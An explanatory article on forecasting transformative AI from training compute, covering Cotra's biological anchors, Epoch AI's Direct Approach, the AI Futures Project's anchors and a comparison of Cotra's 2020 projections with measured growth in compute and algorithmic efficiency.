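# Forecasting AI milestones in training compute rather than calendar years

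## How a question about dates becomes a question about compute

Compute-based forecasting is a method for estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given milestone. The forecaster first estimates how much computation a developer would need to train a system that reaches the milestone. The forecaster then estimates when some developer will have that much available, and that date is the forecast for the milestone. Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known version, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The research groups Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project have since adapted the method.

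The method depends on how developers build current AI systems. They mostly train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, rather than write instructions for each task. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky likens this training to trial and error. The network produces an answer to an example, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network does better on similar examples. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and a bigger network takes more of it per example. A harder task usually takes more examples or longer ones. So it makes sense to ask how much arithmetic a given ability would require, even if nobody can answer very precisely.

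### The units

Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, excluding those used to run it afterwards. FLOP/s means FLOP per second, a measure of hardware speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most advanced of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Because numbers this large are awkward to compare, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is three OOMs larger than GPT-3's.

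Cotra's milestone was transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, had introduced the term in 2016. Cotra quantified this effect in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan, as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the world economy doubles in two and a half years instead of twenty-five.

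An effect on the economy has no training compute to estimate, so Cotra used a narrower proxy, a single trained model that would bring about the transformation if people ran many copies of it everywhere. Cotra told Filan that this proxy could mislead in either direction. Several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could afford to train the single general one, or the compute might become affordable while developers still lacked the data and environments to train on.

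A compute threshold is the training compute at which a given milestone would be reached, using the algorithms of a stated year. The year matters because of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as researchers find ways to get the same result with less compute. Regulators also use "compute threshold" for a legal cutoff. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), for example, projects how many models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP and similar levels, regardless of what those models can do.

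Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, projects that the largest models of the late 2020s or early 2030s will use about 1,000 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, but about a million times its effective compute. Better algorithms account for the other factor of 1,000.

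### Two estimates and a division

Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report, splits the forecast into two questions. How much compute would it take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020? And how likely is it that somebody will be able to afford that much in a particular year? In the simplest case, where effective compute grows at a steady rate, a division joins the answers:

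years to wait = OOMs still missing ÷ OOMs gained per year

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and a forecaster believes that some milestone would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, which is four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Training compute grows by half an OOM a year, a little more than threefold, and algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement each year, which is worth another 0.3 OOM. The two factors multiply, so their OOMs add, and effective compute grows by 0.8 OOM a year. At that rate, closing the four-OOM gap takes five years.

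The model that crosses the threshold in the fifth year uses only about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, two and a half OOMs more than in the starting year. Better algorithms make that as effective as 10³⁰ FLOP would have been in the starting year. A forecaster can instead leave compute at its raw value and lower the threshold to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Both methods give the same date, provided that the forecaster does not apply the algorithmic gain to both compute and the threshold.

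The division also shows how errors affect the forecast date. A forecaster who sets the threshold ten times too high is off by one OOM, which in this example makes the forecast fifteen months too late. One who believes effective compute gains 0.4 OOM a year when it gains 0.8 predicts a wait of ten years instead of five.

Nobody knows a compute threshold to within a factor of ten, of course, so the first estimate has to be a probability distribution and not a number. Turning it into dates takes no new idea. The probability that the milestone has arrived by a given year is the probability that the threshold lies at or below the effective compute available in that year:

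P(milestone by year t) = P(threshold ≤ effective compute in year t)

The table divides the invented forecaster's belief among four possible thresholds and the possibility that no affordable amount of compute would be enough. The last column repeats the calculation with growth falling to 0.4 OOM per year after the fifth year.

| Threshold, with today's algorithms | Probability | OOMs missing | Wait at a steady 0.8 OOM a year | Wait if growth halves after year 5 |
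|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 20% | 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 30% | 4 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 10³² FLOP | 30% | 6 | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10% | 10 | 12.5 years | 20 years |
| Out of reach | 10% | – | never | never |

Adding up the probabilities from the top gives the forecast over dates. With steady growth, the chance is 20% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5, 80% within 7.5 and 90% within 12.5, and it never reaches 100%. The slowdown leaves the median at 5 years but moves the 90% point from 12.5 years to 20. A forecaster can therefore move the later dates a great deal by changing the projection of growth, without changing any beliefs about what the milestone requires.

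Cotra's calculation works the same way, but with finer steps and growth rates that change over time. Cotra told Filan that the threshold distribution covered about 22 OOMs. According to Epoch AI's summary, combining it with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms gave roughly an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The 50% point fell in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the inputs had.

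Karnofsky makes the same argument in dollars. At 2021 prices and with 2021 methods, training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on the hardest tasks people do would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. In the projections, that cost falls while the amount AI developers can spend on one model rises to a trillion dollars and beyond, and the forecast date is when the two amounts meet.

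### Forecasts from the speed of the brain

People predicted when machine intelligence would arrive long before anyone forecast it in training compute. Muehlhauser (2016) traced several predictions by the mathematician I. J. Good to the original texts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 the guess was 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. The 1962 cost estimate, with its wide margin, slightly resembles the later method, but Good offered both the cost and the date as guesses, and the passage does not derive either from the other.

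The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, based their AI forecasts on computing power. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and looked for the year in which computers would match it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, lists the dates each predicted for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost everything a person can. In 1988, Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

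The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the late 1990s, gives an example of this arithmetic. Bostrom assumed that the best machine of the day performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second and that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would need at most 10¹⁷. The gap is 4.8 OOMs, or about sixteen doublings. Supercomputers would close it by about 2015 if speed doubled every twelve months, or by about 2024 if it doubled every eighteen. This is the same division as in the previous section, except that Bostrom used hardware speed where Cotra later used training compute.

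Cotra told Filan that other forecasters of this school expected AGI when a computer as powerful as the brain cost only $1,000 or $10,000, and that their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030.

### From running a brain to training a model

Cotra thought these forecasts put AGI too early because they left out the compute needed for training. A computer as fast as a brain can run a program that does what a brain does, but somebody has to find that program first, and in modern AI that is done by training. In the comparison, Cotra's report replaced the speed needed to run a brain-like system with the total compute needed to train one. Cotra told Filan that something similar may have appeared briefly in public before, but not in a thorough treatment.

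Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A machine of that speed would have needed about three years to train GPT-3, which nobody considered a human-level system. For a transformative model, the hypotheses to which Cotra gave most weight had medians from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and even the lowest of these would take the same machine roughly 300 million years. Developers shorten the time by paying to run very many chips at once, but a desktop computer with the speed of a brain could still go on sale decades before anyone could afford the training.

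That gap also mattered to a disagreement Cotra had noticed among people who discussed the question. One camp thought AGI might come any day because brain-speed computers were already cheap. Another thought current techniques could never produce it and put it perhaps seventy years off. Training costs gave a reason to spread probability over the years in between, since a transformative model could cost far more than one brain-sized computer, but not so much that it had to be many decades away.

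The older comparisons tracked hardware, but Cotra also accounted for better algorithms by converting their expected gains into an equivalent increase in training compute. Forecasters can use this measure, effective compute, to put a larger data centre and a more efficient training method on one scale.

### Who uses it, and what it is not

Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to decide how to spend money. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether TAI could plausibly have a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within ten to twenty years. If so, the foundation would spend more on risks from AI and could target that spending, since funders could guess which institutions and kinds of model would be involved. If there had been no plausible path to TAI within thirty years, slower and broader work, such as programmes for high-school students, would have looked better.

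Other researchers have built the two steps into larger models. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE use the same method to set their training requirements, then add a loop in which AI automates part of AI research, which brings the date forward. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from participants in a tournament on existential risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats "compute-centric models" as a separate category from expert surveys, prediction markets and trend extrapolation.

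Readers most easily confuse compute-based forecasting with trend extrapolation, because both end in a line on a chart. The best-known extrapolation comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, growing from one hour to 128 hours takes seven doublings, or forty-nine months. The calculation uses calendar time and leaves out FLOP, so a forecaster who expects chip supplies to tighten or algorithms to improve faster has no term to adjust. A review posted under Cotra's original announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, compared the compute-based method to a climate model and trend extrapolation to extending a plot of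 past temperatures.

The two approaches can also be combined. The AI Futures Project forecasts the date of a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate the threshold, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons, because they judged that by 2025 benchmark results had become better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. They extrapolate the trend against effective compute rather than calendar time, and separately project how fast effective compute will grow. Cotra had started from biology. In earlier work, Kokotajlo had approached the threshold through a thought experiment about a trillionfold increase in compute, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses no biological reference points.

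## Estimating how much compute a milestone needs

When Cotra wrote in 2020, nobody had trained anything close to a transformative model, so Cotra had to estimate the threshold from indirect evidence. She used six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that give a first guess at the training compute. She gave each anchor a probability distribution and a weight, which is her probability that the true requirement lies roughly where that anchor predicts.

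| Anchor | Assumption | Median threshold, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes some multiple of the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, about half a minute of experience per data point | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, years of experience per data point | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
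| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about nine hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

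The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because models need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. But if the threshold were that low, a company would probably have reached the milestone already. So Cotra ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and discounted values up to 10²⁷, which raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

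To estimate the compute used by evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The second number comes from assuming that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

### One anchor worked through

The three neural-network anchors hold 65% of the weight, and all use the same formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

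With Cotra's central values, the long-horizon version goes like this.

1. Cotra assumed that a network designed by people would be less efficient than the brain and need ten times its 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience.
2. Networks of the time did roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output, and a model working at human speed might produce anything from one output every ten seconds to ten a second. Within that range Cotra picked about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. This gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
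3. Bigger networks need more data. Cotra took the relation from a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs: data points = 1,700 × parameters^0.8. For this network that is about 7 × 10¹⁴, or two per parameter.
4. Each data point takes a year of experience, about 3 × 10⁷ seconds.

The product is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 10³⁸. (The same central values overshoot the medium-horizon and short-horizon medians by factors of about 7 and 20, presumably because Cotra combined whole distributions and not just their middles.)

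Cotra was least sure of the fourth step. The "effective horizon" is how long a model has to act before the training signal shows whether it did well. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. Cotra's argument for a one-year horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. That ability evolved through natural selection, in which each trial lasted a whole generation, so training might need comparably long trials.

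There are also reasons to expect a much shorter horizon. Human overseers can reward a sensible decision without waiting years for its results, and a long decision can often be broken into short steps of reasoning. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts many times longer. Cotra thought such methods would probably shorten the horizon to hours or days, so she gave the medium-horizon anchor the largest weight. Lengthening the horizon from half a minute to a year multiplies the compute estimate by about a million, and we can't determine the right length from the biological evidence.

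### The overall distribution and its revision

The 10% for "none of these" covers the possibility that even as much compute as evolution used would not be enough to train TAI with 2020 methods. In that case, Cotra assumed no TAI this century. Cotra could see someone defending 25%, but not 50%. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used less compute than one second of evolution. If AI needed as much compute as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

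The table gives enough information to estimate the approximate median of the whole distribution. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors account for 35% of the probability, and the lower half of the medium-horizon anchor adds 15%. The median is therefore near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or roughly 10³⁵ once the anchors' overlapping tails are included.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra lowered the compute threshold, mostly because a less capable model now counted as transformative. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work people do remotely. By 2022, automating most of AI research seemed enough, because the automated researchers could then develop everything else. A model for that one field could be smaller, and it could learn from a great deal of existing code, so it might never need the human-like quick learning that had justified long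 horizons. Cotra also added an explicit case for a language model scaled up to about the size of the brain, with only a second of experience per data point. Together with projections of faster growth in compute, these changes moved Cotra's median from about 2050 to about 2040.

By contrast, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study raises the estimated threshold. It found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, not as their 0.8 power, so a network of fixed size needs more data. This exposes a weakness in the method, because Chinchilla also showed how to get better performance from the same compute, which should bring AI closer. Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* attributed the problem to the assumption that the model must be as big as a brain. An animal cannot easily double the data it learns from, since that would take a longer life or faster neurons. Brains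 may therefore be larger than they would need to be with more data, and a smaller network trained for longer might match one. If so, the second step of the derivation gives too high a figure, by an unknown amount.

### A trillion times more compute

A forecaster can also fix the amount of compute and estimate what people could build with it. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020 if computers had magically become a trillion times faster in 2016, while ideas and algorithms developed as they actually did. In this scenario, DeepMind would have spent 10³⁵ FLOP on its StarCraft program instead of 10²³.

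The answer is one point on Cotra's distribution, the probability that the threshold is 10³⁵ FLOP or less. Cotra's median is about 10³⁵ FLOP, which implies an answer of 50%. Kokotajlo answered 90%, and would have answered 99% without allowing for unknown obstacles and other people's disagreement. Kokotajlo estimated that someone who answers 80% and otherwise accepts Cotra's model should expect TAI around 2040 instead of 2050.

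To support the 90%, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* sketches five projects that would fit the budget. One is a brain-sized game-playing model trained on all 30,000 games in an online store and on the text of the internet. Another is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, whose copies divide tasks among themselves like a bureaucracy. The others are a simulated planet on which intelligence evolves, an automated search through engineering designs, and a search over simulated brains. The simulated planet would have to be a million times more efficient than real evolution to fit the budget, but Kokotajlo thought a designer could achieve that by selecting directly for intelligence and skipping early stages such as worms.

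A reviewer who commented on the post liked the question much more than these answers. Forecasters who ask how much compute a technology needs should also ask what else that compute could do, since there may be an easier route to the same result. But the sketches mostly describe inputs. "Spend a million times more on engineering simulations" doesn't specify what engineers would gain from them, so readers have to conclude for themselves that the result would be transformative. Kokotajlo granted that the post only began to argue the point, and said its main purpose was to isolate the disagreement that most affected the forecast date, which it does. The 90% is still a judgement, as are Cotra's weights.

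### From prediction errors to a threshold

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) begin Epoch AI's Direct Approach with a test of imitation. If a skilled judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be able to do the reasoning that such papers require. The next step is to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that passes this test.

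A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. The Chinchilla scaling law predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what a writer will put next. The rest is excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

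Excess loss also has a meaning for the judge. It is the average evidence per token that separates the model's text from human text, on a logarithmic scale. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Roughly, then:

tokens the judge must read ≈ slowdown × 2.2 ÷ excess loss

The slowdown exists because people miss much of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. For example, if a hypothetical model had an excess loss of 0.01, an ideal judge would detect the model after 220 tokens. A human judge who is fifty times slower would need 11,000 tokens, about the length of two scientific papers.

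Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* states that halving the reducible loss doubles the time a judge needs to tell the model's text from a human's. With the exponents that Epoch AI uses (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data), reducible loss falls as about the 0.15 power of compute. Doubling the length of text that passes for human therefore takes about 90 times more compute, or nearly two orders of magnitude.

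This procedure gives an upper bound because imitation is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program can be far stronger than any human without playing like one. Similarly, automating science may well take less compute than imitating scientists closely enough to fool an expert. The bound is "soft" because it holds only if the scaling law continues over many more orders of magnitude and the other inputs are right. Sempere (2023) therefore described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*.

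To turn the bound into an estimate, Epoch AI pulled the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, about the largest training run of the time, by multiplying every distance above it, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. A bound of 10³⁹ FLOP becomes an estimate of 10³⁵. The five-sevenths is a rough adjustment and not a measurement. Using this adjusted distribution and its own projections of compute and algorithms, Epoch got a median date of 2029 for TAI.

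The most uncertain inputs are the length of text that must pass and the slowdown, and Epoch AI took both from a poll of its own staff. The staff based the length on a typical scientific paper, and their 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Each doubling of the length multiplies the compute needed by ninety, so that range alone spans about 13 OOMs. Adding the slowdown brings the total to about 18, if the two guesses are independent. Barnett and Besiroglu's initial distribution is therefore about as wide as Cotra's, which they criticise for spanning more than 20 OOMs.

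Their better argument is that experiments could narrow it. They propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time until each is 90% sure whether a person or a machine wrote it, then comparing the number of words they needed with the number an ideal judge would need. They would also test the method on chess and Go, where we already know how much compute mastery took. No comparable experiment could show how long Cotra's horizon should be.

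The personal estimates that came out of this work are still close to Cotra's. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, a companion post, gives a central guess of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a hard upper limit of about 10⁴⁰. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, its author centred the threshold on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. Everybody involved knew Cotra's numbers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

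### Using AI's own record

The December 2025 version of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* sets the threshold at the effective compute where METR's time-horizon curve reaches the horizon an Automated Coder would have. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to guess that horizon. They expect the curve to steepen, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon.

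By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed about how sharply the time-horizon curve steepens, and different answers gave very different thresholds. So the project added two other anchors, coding speed-up and revenue, and now combines all three.

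The speed-up anchor gets the most weight. It measures how many times faster AI makes the programmers at a leading AI company. In a simplified version, the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and the speed-up from an Automated Coder at about 20, so the gain has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months at Kokotajlo's figure of five months per doubling. The full model uses the present speed-up and its growth rate to estimate the effective compute at which AI could handle all of a company's coding.

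The speed-up an Automated Coder would bring is easier to estimate than its time horizon. The current speed-up is harder to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting there would take almost nine doublings instead of four, so the disagreement about the current speed-up matters more than any plausible disagreement about the end point.

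Revenue is much easier to measure but less closely tied to ability, because it also depends on prices, profit margins and the share of chips that serve customers. The group fits the leading company's revenue to a general index of AI capabilities and guesses how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave nearly the same date. That is mildly reassuring, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously leaned towards the answer it already held.

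### Do biological anchors bear on the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the biological method altogether in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains, evolution and AI developers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount another needs. If he is right, a more careful estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would not improve the forecast. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so he did not mean his objection as reassurance. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) recounts the dispute that followed.

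The width of Cotra's distribution gives the objection some support. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the distribution gives noticeable probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The comment's author had thought before 2020 that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and still thought so after reading the report. The anchors were also hard to check against existing systems. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, but it is hard to compare a model with a mouse on tasks such as writing code.

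The argument resumed in 2026, this time over whether combining several weak anchors makes a stronger estimate. Alexander pointed out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so using only the medium-horizon network anchor barely changes the forecast. A critic replied that this defends the middle of the distribution by conceding that the other anchors add nothing. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, or when the options cover the possibilities. The critic saw little reason to trust the other anchors, because the process that produced them could also produce one based mostly on nematodes.

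Alexander is right about the median, which is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for the medium-horizon anchor and about 10³⁵ for the mixture. But the funders who commissioned the forecast cared most about the chance of TAI within ten or twenty years. That chance comes largely from the low-compute end of the distribution, where it depends on the combined 25% weight that Cotra gave to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Cotra said openly that such weights rest on intuitions that differ from person to person, and averaging the anchors does not make the weights better supported.

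Karnofsky had already suggested a more modest use for the anchors in November 2021, shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but thought the anchors were for bounding the date of TAI, not pinpointing it. If even the training runs implied by the expensive anchors become affordable this century, TAI is likely this century too, whichever anchor is closest to the truth.

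Yudkowsky's objection weakens this argument less than it weakens the median. Evolution produced intelligence, so a search on that scale has worked at least once, and a method that needs less compute would only bring the date forward. The argument therefore gives a latest plausible date but very little information about the earliest. It also depends on compute getting cheaper for decades. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* disputes this assumption, arguing that under Cotra's own conservative projections, developers come nowhere near affording the evolution anchor by 2100.

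## Turning a compute threshold into a date

To put a date on a threshold such as 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly the median of the distribution, Cotra projected effective compute from three quantities:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Each grows at a steady exponential rate and then flattens at a ceiling, following a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale. The AI researcher Rohin Shah listed most of the rates and ceilings in a summary posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*.

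| Trend | Cotra's assumption | Growth per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 6 months to $1 billion in 2025, then about every 2 years | 4x, then 1.4x | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3x | 2 million times the 2020 level, by 2100 |
| Algorithmic progress | Halves the threshold every 2 to 3 years | 1.3x to 1.4x | 1 to 5 OOMs in total, depending on the anchor |

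Cotra left out the length of the training run because she priced compute by the hour, at the rate a cloud company charges to rent a chip, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Forecasters who start from the chips a developer owns need to add run length as a fourth trend, since the same chips do more arithmetic the longer they run.

### Where the rates came from

Cotra's spending forecast starts at about $1 million, the estimated cost of training AlphaStar, and doubles ten times in five years to reach $1 billion. For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it thought a transformative model was within reach. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and Cotra thought they might borrow 10% to 50% of a market value near $1 trillion. This suggested that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole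 project by 2040, and that the final training run might take $100 billion of that. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also quotes the reasoning behind the spending ceiling. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

For hardware, *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down how Cotra thought FLOP per dollar could rise about 144-fold in twenty years. Better transistors supply a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Cheaper production supplies three factors of 2, for instance because manufacturers can spread the cost of a design over more years once designs change more slowly. Lower prices would therefore partly offset a slowdown in chip design. Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts, and thought these figures were the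 most likely in her report to be "knowably mistaken".

Cotra said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020). They retrained six programs published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and the trend across all six was for the compute required to halve every 16 months.

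Cotra then slowed this to a halving every two to three years, because researchers had been directly trying to improve a narrow, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra acknowledged that some readers would prefer to shorten the halving time instead. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed to a hint of this, noting that Hernandez and Brown had already found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems.

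### Forecast and outcome

Cotra's forecast of raw compute held up well to 2025. A billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the frontier models trained in 2024, such as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Errors in the forecast partly offset each other. In 2022 Cotra concluded that the 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, because a better chip had just come out, big companies got discounts and developers were using their chips more fully. But spending fell short of the predicted $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train.

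Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's rates with Epoch AI's measurements, using a 2025 update of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI found that raw training compute grew 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0x, which together make effective compute grow 10.7x a year. Cotra had estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.3x a year. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of benchmark, which was matching AlexNet's performance. That had become an easy task, and later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

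Alexander mistakenly writes in the retrospective that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4x (1.4 for spending, 1.3 for hardware and 1.3 for algorithms). The 3.6x is Epoch AI's measured growth in raw compute, which the retrospective gives correctly a few paragraphs earlier, so the error makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. *Slowdown After 2028* gets almost the same growth rate as Epoch AI, 3.55x a year, by comparing the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026.

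The corrected comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, though, because the forecast had spending quadrupling every year before 2025. Effective compute therefore grew about 7x a year in that period. Most of the gap between 2.4x and 10.7x comes from Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress throughout the forecast and the sharp slowdown in spending expected from 2025.

### From 2050 to 2031

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below 10³⁵. If compute grows 2.4x a year, or 0.38 OOMs, reaching 10³⁵ FLOP takes about 30 years (11.5 ÷ 0.38). If it grows 10.7x a year, or 1.03 OOMs, it takes about 11 years. The table adds three intermediate cases.

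| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Date for 10³⁵ FLOP | Delay if the threshold is one OOM higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.4x a year | 2050 | 2.6 years |
| Same, with Hernandez and Brown's algorithmic rate unadjusted | 3.1x | 2043 | 2.0 years |
| Measured raw compute, Cotra's algorithmic rate | 4.7x | 2037 | 1.5 years |
| Cotra's raw compute, measured algorithmic rate | 5.6x | 2035 | 1.3 years |
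| Both as measured | 10.7x | 2031 | 1.0 year |

The top row is close to Cotra's unrounded median of 2052 (Alexander gives 2053). The constant 2.4x simplifies Cotra's curve, which rises faster before 2025 and more slowly once spending nears its ceiling, but these differences partly cancel.

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the forecast to 2035, and correcting raw compute alone moves it to 2037. The algorithmic error was therefore only slightly larger, though Alexander says that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close. Cotra's decision to use a slower rate of algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown's accounts for about seven years by itself.

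Faster growth also makes the date less sensitive to the threshold. Crossing the 22 OOMs of Cotra's threshold distribution takes 58 years if compute grows 2.4x a year, but only 21 years at 10.7x. At the measured rate, disputes about the right biological anchor affect the date much less than they seemed to in 2020.

The 2031 date assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year for eleven years, a gain of more than five orders of magnitude, but Cotra's ceiling was between one and five. Anyone who uses the measured rate in Cotra's model therefore has to raise the ceiling too, and the measurements so far do not show how high it should be.

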